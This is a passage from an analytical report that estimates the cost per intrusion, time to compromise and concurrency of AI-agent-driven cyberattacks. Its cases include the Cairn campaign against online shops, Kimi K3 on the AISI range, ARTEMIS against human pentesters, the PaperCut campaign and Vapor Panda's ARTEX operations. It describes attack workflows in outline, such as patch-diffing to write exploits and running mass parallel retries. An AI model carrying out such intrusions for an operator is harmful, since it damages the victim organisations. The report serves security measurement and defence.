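The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The number of targets cancels out of the last two rows, so their $50 result depends only on the $5,000 and the count of successes. The 10% success rate may not have been measured in this campaign. The Ritz Herald's *One Hacker, $5,000, More Than 100 Breaches* presents it as the campaign's own rate, but the Russian article describes it as an average over the groups NorForge studied, whose tasks differed. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* calls it typical of the AI hacking tools the company has followed.

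TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the $5,000 is an estimate. Fagerland inferred the model from the name of a software component, which suggested that the operator was running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model. If the agents actually used a model ten times as expensive per token, each success cost $500.

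The count of successes could be too low or too high. A break-in takes most of a day, so some attacks were probably still under way in mid-October, and a few of those may have succeeded later. But the agents had no flag to confirm a success, and Wiz Research and Irregular expect results from real systems to be noisier for that reason. The Next Web, a technology news site, could not independently confirm all of the break-ins.

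Victims have confirmed only a handful of the intrusions. Reuters identified the victims by examining the operator's activity on Cairn. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the attack had hit a standalone site that held only product support information. Deere, which makes farm equipment, said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website run by one of its suppliers. Two smaller businesses confirmed that they were breached, and the other victims in the data did not reply to Reuters. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took, if any.

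### What the $50 leaves out

NorForge's estimate covers the cost of tokens for both successful and failed targets. Nobody has published the campaign's other costs. The following table uses invented amounts for them, assuming 100 successes and $50 an hour for the operator's time, to show which costs could matter.

| Item | What is known | Assumed total | Per intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | about $5,000, estimated | $5,000 | $50 |
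| Setting up the harness | Cairn is free | 20 hours, $1,000 | $10 |
| Servers and accounts | 14 dashboards | $500 | $5 |
| List of targets | over 1,200 sites in four countries | $200 | $2 |
| Supervision | very short instructions | 2 hours a day for 3 weeks, $2,100 | $21 |
| Making use of the access | nothing | 1 hour per site, $5,000 | $50 |
| Total | | $13,800 | $138 |

On these assumptions, the full cost is nearly three times the token cost, and the operator's time makes up 59% of the full cost. At $10 an hour for the operator's time, an intrusion would cost about $73. The harness is the only fixed cost, so the cost per intrusion would be $228 in a campaign a tenth the size and $129 in one ten times the size. Past about a hundred successes, a better harness matters mainly if it raises the yield or cuts the cost per target.

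The last item is the hardest to guess. Fagerland thought the operator wanted lasting access to shops and their payment systems for later use. If only one site in five earned the operator anything, each profitable intrusion would have cost $690. Other Cairn users pursued money more directly. One stole a large amount of credit card data, and another tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

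### The price of finishing "The Last Ones"

Laboratory testers can count every attempt and verify every success, which nobody could do for the NorForge campaign. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on AISI's simulated corporate network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports one complete takeover in ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. On average, the model reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, and 28.5 for the best American models.

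The institutes did not report a cost, but Kimi lists prices of $0.30 per million cached input tokens, $3 per million for other input and $15 per million for output. The next table applies these prices to full attempts of 100 million tokens. The second row uses the illustrative mix from the background section, which is about 96% cached reads.

| Assumed mix | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed range |
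|---|---|---|
| All cached reads | $30 | $300 |
| Illustrative mix | $49 | $487 |
| Illustrative mix, no cache discount | $308 | $3,084 |
| All output | $1,500 | $15,000 |

The most plausible of these figures is about $490, if the agent reused its cached text as efficiently as the Opus models did. The successful attempt may have stopped early, but the figure would still be at least about $440, because the nine failed attempts alone cost that much.

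Having only one success is a bigger source of uncertainty. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate between 0.25% and 44.5%, so even if the cost per attempt is exactly right, the cost per completed range could be from about $110 to $19,000.

A model that costs more per attempt could cost no more per success if it succeeds more often. The best publicly released closed-weight model finished the range in 7 of 10 attempts, so it could cost up to $340 per attempt and still match Kimi K3's $487 per completed range. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. At the $425 per attempt estimated earlier, it would cost about $710 per completed range, which is too close to Kimi K3's cost to distinguish given the uncertainty. An attacker with the better model would also need fewer attempts, and so have fewer chances of being caught.

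Kimi K3 took over the network but did not reach the top tier of ExploitBench on any of the 41 browser flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. A model's cost per intrusion can therefore be measurable on a weak network even when its cost per exploit on a hard target is not.

### Agents and professionals by the hour

Penetration testers are professionals whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them and several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. All started with the permissions of a student account. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model launches other agents to investigate leads and a separate module checks their reports.

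Two versions of ARTEMIS each ran for 16 hours. The version that used only GPT-5 cost $291.47, or $18.21 an hour, and the one that combined several models cost $944.07, or $59 an hour. The paper compares these costs with the average salary of an American penetration tester, $125,034 a year, which is about $60 an hour over 2,080 working hours.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second overall cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a salaried professional. The paper's summary mentions that ranking alongside a cost of $18 an hour, but the $18 figure is for a different version, which came seventh and beat five of the ten professionals.

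Lin and colleagues scored only the first ten hours, so the next table counts ten hours of each version's spending, assuming a constant rate. For the professionals, it uses either ten hours' salary at $60 an hour or the $2,000 flat fee they actually received.

| | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | ARTEMIS, several models | Average of ten professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of ten hours | $182 | $590 | $600 or $2,000 |
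| Valid findings | 6 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 6.9 |
| Cost per valid finding | $30 | $66 | $87 or $290 |
| Total score | 53.2 | 95.2 | 61.2 |

The score rewards serious and technically difficult findings. The cheap version scored slightly below the average professional at less than a third of the salary cost, which supports Lin and colleagues' claim that such agents are competitive on cost. However, the sample was too small for statistical tests, and each version ran only once.

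The hourly figures exclude ARTEMIS's development and the member of the research team who watched the agents throughout. Paying that person $60 an hour would raise the cheap version's cost to $78 an hour. A criminal would not need the supervision, which was there to protect the university, but would have to face the university's defences. Its IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions they would otherwise have blocked.

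NorForge's count may also include false reports. Only 55% of the reports from ARTEMIS's cheap version and 82% of those from its other version were valid. If the same shares of NorForge's 100 reported break-ins were real, each real one would have cost $61 to $91 in tokens. This is a rough estimate, because a successful break-in may be easier to recognise than a flaw, and Fagerland may have discarded doubtful cases.

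The two studies differ much more in the cost of an hour of agent time. In NorForge's campaign, 100 successes at 23 hours each add up to 2,300 hours. Even if the whole $5,000 went to those successes, an hour would have cost only $2.17, about an eighth of the hourly cost of the cheap ARTEMIS version. TechRadar writes that failed attempts lasted about as long, and counting them would lower the figure to about 18 cents. Much of the gap could be explained if the campaign used a cheap model or its agents spent hours waiting for slow scans. ARTEMIS also ran up to eight agents at once, and its hourly cost covers all of them. The $5,000 figure may also be too low.

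### What each price buys

The cost of a successful intrusion depends on the hourly rate, the number of hours and the chance of success. AISI thinks an expert would need 20 hours for "The Last Ones", which would cost $1,200 at $60 an hour, or $2,400 per success if the expert succeeds half the time. Kimi K3's $487 is lower than either, but it comes from one success, and nobody has timed experts on the whole range.

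The three sets of figures also start and end in different places:

| | NorForge campaign | Kimi K3 | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | about $50 per website | about $490 per completed range | $18 or $59 per hour |
| Starting point | the open internet | a foothold inside the network | a student account |
| Target | any of 1,200 live websites | one simulated network without defenders | one live network with lenient defenders |
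| Result | a file on one site that lets the attacker run commands | control of the whole network | a list of weaknesses |

The cost per compromised website is lower when the attacker can choose among many targets. The operator didn't care which of the 1,200 shops were breached, and $50 would not cover breaking into any particular one. Kimi K3 had only one network to attack, but the network's designers had made sure that a path through it existed.

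A website often runs on a server with no connection to the company's internal network, so getting from the open internet to control of a company probably costs more than the sum of the two figures, about $540. SharkNinja's was a standalone site, and the one Cummins was investigating belonged to a supplier. Suppose that of 100 compromised sites, 20 handle payments and 5 connect to an internal network. The same $5,000 of tokens would then come to $50 per website, $250 per payment system and $1,000 per foothold in an internal network. Taking over one of those networks would bring the total to about $1,500, if Kimi K3 did as well there as on the range and could keep trying until it succeeded. A real company's defenders might end the attempt long before the tenth try.

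## Time to compromise

The operator that NorForge watched needed about 23 hours for a typical break-in, while Quantro's agents took a median of 11 minutes to write an exploit. These times can't be compared directly, because Quantro's agents attacked copies of programs with known flaws, whereas the operator's agents had to find a way into strangers' websites. Security companies describe both kinds of figure as speed, so a reader has to check which events each measurement starts and ends with.

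### Four clocks

| Measure | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run time | an agent begins an attempt | the attempt succeeds or reaches its limit |
| Time to compromise | the attacker begins work on a target | the attacker reaches a stated level of access |
| Breakout time | an intruder gains a first foothold | the intruder moves to another system in the same network |
| Time-to-exploit | the vendor publishes a fix or the flaw becomes public | someone first exploits the flaw, as far as anyone knows |

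Run time and time to compromise differ because an attacker may need several runs. Suppose ten one-hour runs against a target fail and an eleventh succeeds after an hour. The time to compromise is 11 hours if the runs happen one after another and one hour if they all start together. The attacker pays for 11 agent-hours either way.

Time-to-exploit is measured per vulnerability rather than per attacker, so it can be short because one group was quick, even if every other attacker took months.

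The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, in hours of human work, not how long the agent takes to do it. An agent with a 14-hour horizon might finish 14 hours' worth of human work in 40 minutes or in two days. Faster chips would shorten its run time but leave its horizon unchanged.

### Effort instead of time

Researchers were looking for a measure of this kind long before language models existed. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, started from the mathematics that engineers use for equipment failures. An engineer can measure a pump's mean time to failure because the pump wears out as it runs. A computer that nobody attacks can go for years without a breach, however weak it is, so calendar time is a poor measure of its security. They proposed using the attacker's effort instead, which might include hours, money,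 equipment and skill. If E is the effort needed for a breach, the counterpart of a pump's reliability is

R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the chance that the system is still secure after an attacker has spent effort e.

Two measures from earlier sections are special cases. If effort is counted in tokens, the capability curve is 1 − R. If effort is counted in dollars and the attacker keeps making independent attempts, the expected cost per success is the mean of E. Littlewood and colleagues called their proposal tentative and left open, among other problems, how to combine different kinds of effort into one number. Agents reduce that problem because much of the effort is now billed, though the operator's skill still isn't.

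*A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) proposes that an intrusion has three phases, based on experiments in which students attacked a university computer system. In the learning phase, attackers study the system and rarely succeed. In the standard attack phase, they try known methods and succeed much more often. In the third phase, they have run out of known methods and have to invent new ones, and successes become rare again.

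During the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, meaning that an attacker's chance of success in the next hour did not depend on how long they had already worked. Dividing cost by success rate relies on the same assumption. Jorgensen and colleagues found a different pattern for agents, whose chance of success on any one task is low at first and then climbs steeply. The two findings are compatible because the students faced a system with many weaknesses of varying difficulty, and times across a mixture of tasks can look much more random than times on any single task.

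McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006) turned the idea into an estimate in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*. An attacker may already have an exploit that works, may know of a flaw but have to obtain an exploit for it, or may have to find a new flaw. In simplified form, the expected time is

T = P × t_ready + (1 − P) × (1 − u) × t_write + (1 − P) × u × t_find

where P is the chance that the attacker has an exploit ready and u is the chance that the known flaws lead nowhere. They set t_ready at one day. For each try at t_write they used 5.8 days, which was then the average delay between a flaw's disclosure and the appearance of an exploit.

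With invented values of P = 0.3, u = 0.1 and 60 days to find a new flaw, and assuming that one try at an exploit is enough, T is 0.3 + 3.7 + 4.2, or about 8.2 days. If an agent cuts the time to write an exploit from 5.8 days to four hours, T falls to 4.6 days. The middle term almost disappears, but the search for a new flaw, which is rarely needed but slow, still adds 4.2 days. McQueen and colleagues found a similar effect on the defenders' side. In their case study of an industrial control system, fixes removed 86% of the vulnerabilities, but the time to compromise the component on the main attack route rose by only 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill.

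### Runs that never succeed

A run that reaches its limit without success has no measured time to compromise. The evaluator knows only that success would have taken longer than the limit. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and leaving it out makes attacks look faster than they are.

Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs, each with a limit of 10 hours. Four succeed, after 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, and the other six reach the limit.

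| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the four successes | 2.5 hours |
| Average of all ten, with each failure counted as 10 hours | 7 hours |
| Total hours divided by number of successes | 17.5 hours |

The 2.5-hour average covers only successful runs, so it can never exceed the 10-hour limit, however hard the task is. The 7-hour average is also too low as a time to compromise, because it counts each failed run as a success at 10 hours. An attacker who makes one run after another, stopping any that reaches 10 hours, would need an average of 17.5 hours per success. This is calculated like expected cost per success, with hours in place of dollars.

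The 17.5 hours would also be the average time to success for a single run without a time limit, but only if the chance of success per hour stayed constant. In the example, all the successes came in the first four hours, and the other six runs then failed to succeed in a further 36 hours of combined work. At a constant rate that would happen about 13% of the time, which hints that the remaining runs were stuck. An attacker who stopped each run after four hours would have spent 34 hours on the same four successes, or 8.5 hours per success.

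A median is often safer than a mean because it does not depend on how long the slowest runs would have taken. Here even the median is unknown because fewer than half of the runs succeeded. The evaluator can still report that 40% succeeded within 10 hours.

When runs stop at different times, the usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each success, it multiplies the estimated share of targets not yet compromised by the fraction of the remaining runs that did not succeed at that moment. For example, in a set of five runs, two succeed at 2 and 6 hours, the operator halts one at 4 hours, and two continue to 10 hours without success. The estimated share falls to 4/5 at 2 hours. Only three runs remain at 6 hours, so it then falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. The halted run counts only until it was halted. The method assumes that the operator didn't halt it because it was going badly, which is unlikely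 for most attackers.

### From an empty workspace to a stranger's network

GreyNoise, a threat intelligence company with a worldwide network of internet sensors, collected the best timing data on any attack of 2026. The target was PaperCut, a print management program. An attacker who was probably a Russian speaker used OpenAI's Codex harness and a DeepSeek model to run hundreds of agents against PaperCut servers that still had two recently disclosed flaws. GreyNoise was watching the attacker's own infrastructure, so it didn't have to reconstruct the times from what victims noticed.

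| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory | |
| 31 August, 14:44 | Attacker creates a workspace and downloads the software | 0 |
| 15:54 | Comparison of fixed and unfixed versions; work on exploits | 1 h 10 min |
| 16:09 | New scanning tool finds 462 possible targets | 1 h 25 min |
| 16:35 | Attacker builds a private test network | 1 h 50 min |
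| 18:39 | First real victim, in Australia | 3 h 55 min |
| 21:00 | Domain administrator access at that victim | 6 h 15 min |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Agents launch the full campaign | 17 h 45 min |
| 23:12 | Last break-in of the day; more than 223 systems so far | 32 h 27 min |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in observed | 49 h |

The attacker compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The learning phase, in Jonsson and Olovsson's terms, happened once and took 3 hours 55 minutes, which was the time to compromise for the first victim. The attacker used the resulting tool on every later victim, so for most of them the time to compromise was however long the tool took to run.

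Time to compromise could also be counted from 27 August, when PaperCut published its advisory, which would make it four days to this attacker's first victim. The time-to-exploit of the two flaws may be even shorter. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, PaperCut confirmed in late August that attackers were using the flaws and released emergency fixes. If someone else had exploited them before this attacker began, the time-to-exploit could be zero or negative even though this attacker was no faster.

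Getting from a print server to control of the whole organisation was much less reliable. The attacker gained domain administrator access at only 12 of the 395 organisations (3%). This took between 5 and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at a high school in the United States. GreyNoise also reports delays of several days at some victims because the attacker didn't follow up, so the 5 to 144 minutes must count only active work on a victim.

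The count of 12 may be slightly off. GreyNoise's timeline puts the first domain takeover in Australia, but its table of victims by country shows none there.

The other 383 organisations are censored observations, so the working time per domain takeover depends on how long the agents spent on them. If the agents averaged an hour on each success and spent 10 minutes on each of the other organisations, they worked about 6 hours per takeover. If they spent 144 minutes on each of the others, they worked about 78 hours per takeover, and both figures are far above five minutes.

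The censoring isn't random, either. GreyNoise lists domain administrator access at 8 of the 78 organisations (about 10%) that the agents entered in the first hour of the full campaign, but at only 4 of the other 317 (1.3%). The attacker may have started with the most promising targets or lost interest in the later ones. In either case, the 12 successes are a poor sample of all 395 organisations.

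### Eleven organisations in 26 seconds

At the start of the full campaign, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, or one every 2.4 seconds. This rate measures throughput, the number of successful compromises per unit of time, which depends on how many attacks run in parallel. Each break-in may have taken longer than 2.4 seconds. If 200 attacks start together and each takes five minutes, the successes all arrive at nearly the same time, five minutes after the start.

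Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* supports this reading. Blackpoint, which sells security services, found the attacker's files in a directory left open to the internet on the same server. One script could attack 200 targets at once and retry the ones it failed to compromise for up to 100 rounds. If a target was compromised in the fifth round, timing only that round would leave out the four failed ones and make the target look much weaker than it was.

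The burst didn't last. At 11 victims every 26 seconds, the agents would have entered about 1,500 organisations in an hour, far more than the 78 they entered. The attacker had also spent part of the previous day writing the exploit and building the target list.

### Six hours, three days or two weeks

Kaspersky, a Russian security vendor, examined a slower case in which the victims were educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Algérie360's *Cyberattaques pilotées par l'IA* dates the case to September and October 2026. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source testing platform in which a language model on the attackers' server chooses commands and a small program on the victim's machine runs them.

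Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* gives a timeline for one of the intrusions. The attackers entered by hand through a compromised database server, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed the agent's program, it took two minutes to secure its position and examine the machine, and about five hours to map the network. A few days later, it took less than an hour to spread to other machines, collect passwords and copy a database. The takeover of domain administrator accounts came three to four days after the installation.

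| Clock | Time |
|---|---|
| Recorded agent activity | about 6 hours |
| From installing the agent to domain administrator accounts | 3 to 4 days |
| From the attackers' first recorded activity | about 18 or 19 days |

The agent was visibly active for 6% to 8% of the three or four days. It may have done other work that left no trace, and these times come from a single incident. CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026) reports that Kaspersky couldn't establish whether one operator controlled all the servers involved.

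The difference in active time from PaperCut is modest. The intrusion at the first PaperCut victim went from entry to domain control in 2 hours 20 minutes, compared with about 6 hours here. Most of the gap between "hours" and "days" is time when nothing was happening.

### Breakout times

CrowdStrike, another security vendor, has published an average breakout time for criminal intrusions every year since well before agents could carry one out. Its annual threat reports give these averages:

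| Year of the intrusions | Average breakout time |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes |
| 2022 | 84 minutes |
| 2023 | 62 minutes |
| 2024 | 48 minutes |
| 2025 | 29 minutes |

The fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* describes the change since 2024 as a 65% increase in speed, which is about a 40% cut in time.

The average had already halved between 2021 and 2024, when hardly any intruders had agents that could act alone, so something other than these agents was making intruders faster. Stolen passwords are one likely reason, since an intruder who can log in to the next machine doesn't need to attack it. The average fell more steeply in 2025 than in any earlier year of the series, which could reflect help from AI or an increase in whatever was already making intruders faster.

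The average covers only intrusions in which CrowdStrike saw a breakout. Intruders who were caught or gave up before breaking out are missing, like the failed runs in the ten-run example. If defenders got better at stopping slow intruders, the average would fall even though no attacker had become faster.

Breakout time isn't comparable with PaperCut's 5 to 144 minutes either. Some PaperCut servers ran with domain administrator rights, so the attacker could take over the domain without first moving to a second machine.

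### A time-to-exploit below zero

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, calculates the mean time from the release of a fix to the first exploitation. It fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 44 days in 2020 and early 2021, 32 days in 2021–2022 and 5 days in 2023. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, Czarniak (2026) cites the latest value of −7 days from Mandiant's M-Trends 2026 report, and takes it to mean that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a fix exists.

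A mean of −7 days doesn't show that attackers typically exploit flaws a week before the fix. If attackers first exploited seven of ten flaws 10 days after the fix and the other three 47 days before it, the mean would be (70 − 141) / 10, or about −7 days. Yet they would have exploited none of the flaws a week early, and the median would be 10 days after the fix. The seven-to-three split is realistic. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found that attackers had used nearly three in ten of the flaws on its 2025 list on or before the day of publication (cited in GreyNoise, 2026).

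The same example shows how AI could affect the mean. An agent that writes an exploit by studying the fix, as in the PaperCut campaign, can't begin until the fix is out. It could bring the seven later flaws down to zero days, which would lower the mean to −14, but it couldn't make any value negative. A negative value requires someone to know about the flaw before the vendor has fixed it. AI could contribute to negative values by finding zero-days, but so could human researchers and brokers who sell unpublished flaws.

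The mean can also fall without any change in what attackers do. If investigators learned that the three early flaws had been exploited for 67 days before the fix instead of 47, the mean would drop to −13, almost as far as if attackers had exploited the other seven instantly. The mean also falls when a vendor takes longer to release a fix after the first attacks.

Most of the drop, from 63 days to 5, had happened by 2023. The earliest agent experiment on known vulnerabilities described above appeared in 2024, so AI agents can't explain that part of the trend. The mean of −7 days is for 2025, before the 2026 campaigns in which researchers detected agents in use, and it doesn't show how any exploit was made.

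GreyNoise also reports that over half of the surges it identified in scanning aimed at 18 makers of network equipment came within three weeks before the same vendor disclosed a flaw, with a median lead of 11 days. Some attackers may therefore know about flaws before they are disclosed. But large vendors disclose flaws often, so the result is stronger evidence if disclosures are more common in the three weeks after a surge than in an ordinary three-week period.

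### What limits an agent's speed

An agent has to see the result of one step before it can choose the next. For n steps that depend on one another, the time is roughly

T = n × (g + w) + q

where g is the time the model takes to read the conversation and write its next command, w is the time the command takes to run, and q is any time spent waiting for a person.

If a model writes 500 tokens per step at 50 tokens a second, takes two more seconds to read its input, and runs one 30-second command per step, each step lasts 42 seconds and 60 steps take 42 minutes. A model twice as fast would take 36 minutes, and an infinitely fast one would take 30, because the commands would still have to run. A better model can reduce that minimum only by taking fewer steps or choosing quicker tools.

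ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* describes an attack on British schools that the security vendor Bitdefender attributes to a person working with an agent loop. After one command failed, the attacker ran it again 41 seconds later, tried a modified version after another 49 seconds, and switched to a different tool 47 seconds after that. At about 46 seconds a step, 100 dependent steps would take 76 minutes. The fastest PaperCut domain takeover took five minutes, enough time for only six or seven such steps. That attacker probably relied mostly on prepared scripts, having assembled a kit for each target in advance.

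Generating output can also take hours in a long attack. The illustrative cost estimate for a 100-million-token run on AISI's range included 0.7 million output tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the model would need 3.9 hours to generate those tokens alone. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours for the whole attack.

Several agents working at once can shorten the parts of an attack that don't depend on one another, such as checking many machines for weaknesses. CrowdStrike found that a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda used a main agent to hand work to planners and workers, which shared what they learned. Help Net Security reports that the planning agents read about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion. If each reading covered 100,000 tokens and took 10 seconds, the 14,000 readings would take about 39 hours one after another. Ten agents working at once could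 do them in about four hours if none had to wait for another's results.

People cause the longest delays. Transcripts show Vapor Panda's operator stepping in at decision points. In the PaperCut campaign, the agent asked for permission to continue at 16:04, and the next recorded event came almost five minutes later. Recorded activity then stopped for ten hours after the first domain takeover, from midnight to 10 a.m. Moscow time, which would fit an operator who was asleep. The attackers Kaspersky described mostly restarted their server during Chinese business hours. At the PaperCut victims where the attacker took domain control days after the break-in, GreyNoise attributes the whole delay to the attacker not returning sooner.

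## Attacking many targets at once

The campaign that NorForge observed broke into nearly five websites a day. A typical break-in took 23 hours, but many attempts ran at the same time. Describing such a campaign requires two measures in addition to throughput (successful compromises per unit of time) and yield (the share of attacked targets compromised).

Concurrency is the number of attempts running at once. Targets per operator is the number of targets a campaign attacks divided by the number of people running it. That figure needs a stated time period, because one person could attack 1,200 websites in three weeks or three years.

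### From concurrency to throughput

Suppose an operator keeps C attempts running and starts a new one whenever another ends. If attempts last L hours on average, C / L of them end every hour. A share p of those succeed, so

throughput = C × p / L

Successes and failures can differ in length, so L has to be an average over both. If successful attempts last L_s hours and failed ones L_f,

L = p × L_s + (1 − p) × L_f

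When each target gets exactly one attempt, p is also the yield.

Rearranging the formula gives the concurrency behind NorForge's figures. The operator had about 100 successes in the three weeks (504 hours) after 25 September. With a yield of 10% and 23 hours an attempt,

C = (100 / 504) × 23 / 0.10 ≈ 45.6

About 45 attempts therefore had to be running at all times, an average of only about three for each of the 14 control panels listed in *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний*.

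The estimate assumes that failures last as long as successes, as TechRadar reports, but The Business Times gives the 23 hours only for successful intrusions. Nine attempts in ten failed, so the length of a failure matters far more than the length of a success:

| Average length of a failed attempt | Agent-hours for 1,000 attempts | Attempts running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 6,800 | 13.5 |
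| 10 hours | 11,300 | 22.4 |
| 23 hours | 23,000 | 45.6 |
| 50 hours | 47,300 | 93.8 |

Any of these rows is possible. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* describes other operations on the same platform, Cairn, that lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. A Cairn operation ends when the model decides it has met the goal or run out of options, or when the operator stops it.

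Running more attempts at once raises daily spending but not the cost per success. At NorForge's average of $5 an attempt, 45.6 attempts at a time cost about $240 a day. An operator running twice as many would spend about $480 a day and break into twice as many sites, as long as enough sites were left to attack.

### One target or many

An operator can run agents in parallel against a single target, hoping that at least one gets in, or give each agent its own target. The next table compares the two approaches for 45 attempts with an average success rate of 10%.

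| Where the 10% comes from | 45 attempts on one target | One attempt on each of 45 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 10% chance on any target | 99% chance of getting in | 4.5 targets on average |
| One target in ten always falls and the rest never do | 10% chance of getting in | 4.5 targets on average |

Running parallel attempts against one target hardly helps if the failures share a cause, as with repeated attempts. It can save time because the attacker needs only the fastest success, but each attempt has to be long enough to succeed, as when an attacker splits a token budget.

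Spending per target varies between real campaigns. NorForge's operator spent about $5 per target. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) describes an operator who had agents attack ten services that distribute unofficial iPhone apps, from 14 to 29 October 2026. The agents processed about 36 billion tokens, which Check Point priced at $700 to $1,500, or $70 to $150 per target. They collected more than 300 certificates for signing apps, but only three were usable, so each usable certificate cost $233 to $500.

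### The campaigns side by side

The iPhone operator used ARTEX, an open-source platform for penetration testing. The espionage group Vapor Panda also ran its planner and worker agents on it. According to Help Net Security, the group used a single ARTEX controller to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers and American semiconductor and defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations, where it installed a backdoor, and saw it guessing passwords at 12 or more others.

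The 1.4 billion input tokens that the planning agents used in one of these intrusions would have cost about $27 to $58 at the iPhone operator's rate of 2 to 4 cents per million tokens. That rate was for a mix of DeepSeek and Kimi, and Vapor Panda ran mostly on DeepSeek. The estimate leaves out the worker agents, and CrowdStrike may have picked a case with unusually heavy token use, so it is a weak guide to the cost of attacking the other targets.

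Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found a smaller campaign with a much higher success rate. Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 Cairn operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access or took data at 10 of them. Unit 42 believes one person or a small team attacked all 19 within two weeks. Even if all 25 operations took place in those two weeks and lasted 50 hours each, fewer than four would have been running at once on average.

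Another Unit 42 case involved many more targets. In July 2026, IT Brew reported that an attacker had tried to exploit more than 400, and Unit 42 confirmed that the attacker had exploited three. An agent running on DeepSeek searched for targets and started attacks without help, but Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to manual exploitation.

In 2025, a group that Anthropic named GTG-1002 and linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 targets and got into a few. Express Computer's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* reports that one person compromised nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, using commercial AI systems to carry out the exploitation.

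| Campaign | Targets attacked | Targets breached | Yield | Days | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops (Cairn) | over 1,200 | over 100 | about 8% | 21 | one, or one group |
| Vapor Panda (ARTEX) | over 200 | 9 confirmed, about 140 claimed | under 5%, or about 70% | 11 | unclear; one controller |
| 19 organisations (Cairn) | at least 19 | 10 | about 53% | 14 | one or a small team |
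| Unit 42's July case | over 400 | 3 | under 1% | – | one |
| GTG-1002 (Claude Code) | about 30 | a few | low | – | a group |
| Mexican agencies | – | 9 | – | about 50 | one |

The yields don't rank the tools, because the two Cairn campaigns used the same platform and their yields still differ by a factor of more than six. One operator accepted any online shop as a target, while the other chose particular organisations and helped the agents. A task against a semiconductor supplier included network addresses and shared passwords gathered beforehand.

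Targets per operator is even harder to work out from the table, because investigators usually see a server and have to guess how many people use it. Reuters describes one hacker behind the attacks on shops, but NorForge's account refers to a group. The figure would be 1,200 targets in three weeks for one operator, or 240 each for five.

Concurrency appears even less often in these accounts. Dream, a security company, recovered an attack framework that ran eight agents in parallel. With the NorForge campaign's yield and attempt length, eight agents working separately would compromise about 0.8 targets a day, or about 17 in three weeks.

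### Targeted, breached and impacted

Both figures for Vapor Panda's yield come from CrowdStrike. The company confirmed activity at nine organisations in its written report, but The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) relays its statement to the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of the targets had been compromised. The larger count includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded. Throughput is 0.8 organisations a day on the first count and 12.7 on the second.

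Both counts could be right if they describe different events. An intruder can get into a mail server and leave without installing anything, which would count as a compromise but not as post-exploitation activity. Comparing Vapor Panda with the attacks on shops therefore depends on knowing what level of access each count requires, and CrowdStrike, which sells detection software, doesn't state that level for the 140.

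A long list of targets is not in itself evidence that AI agents have increased an attacker's reach, because a simple script can try passwords at hundreds of organisations. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* reports that another Chinese-linked group tried common passwords against more than 340 organisations. CrowdStrike wrote in its press release that the campaign "impacted" more than 340, which could mean anything from a failed login to a stolen database. Neither account attributes the campaign to AI agents.

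### Commands, messages and findings

Some reports measure activity instead of victims. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that an intruder typing by hand issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. But the number of victims doesn't necessarily rise in proportion, because an agent may need many commands to do what a person does in one, and it can spend hours on commands that achieve nothing.

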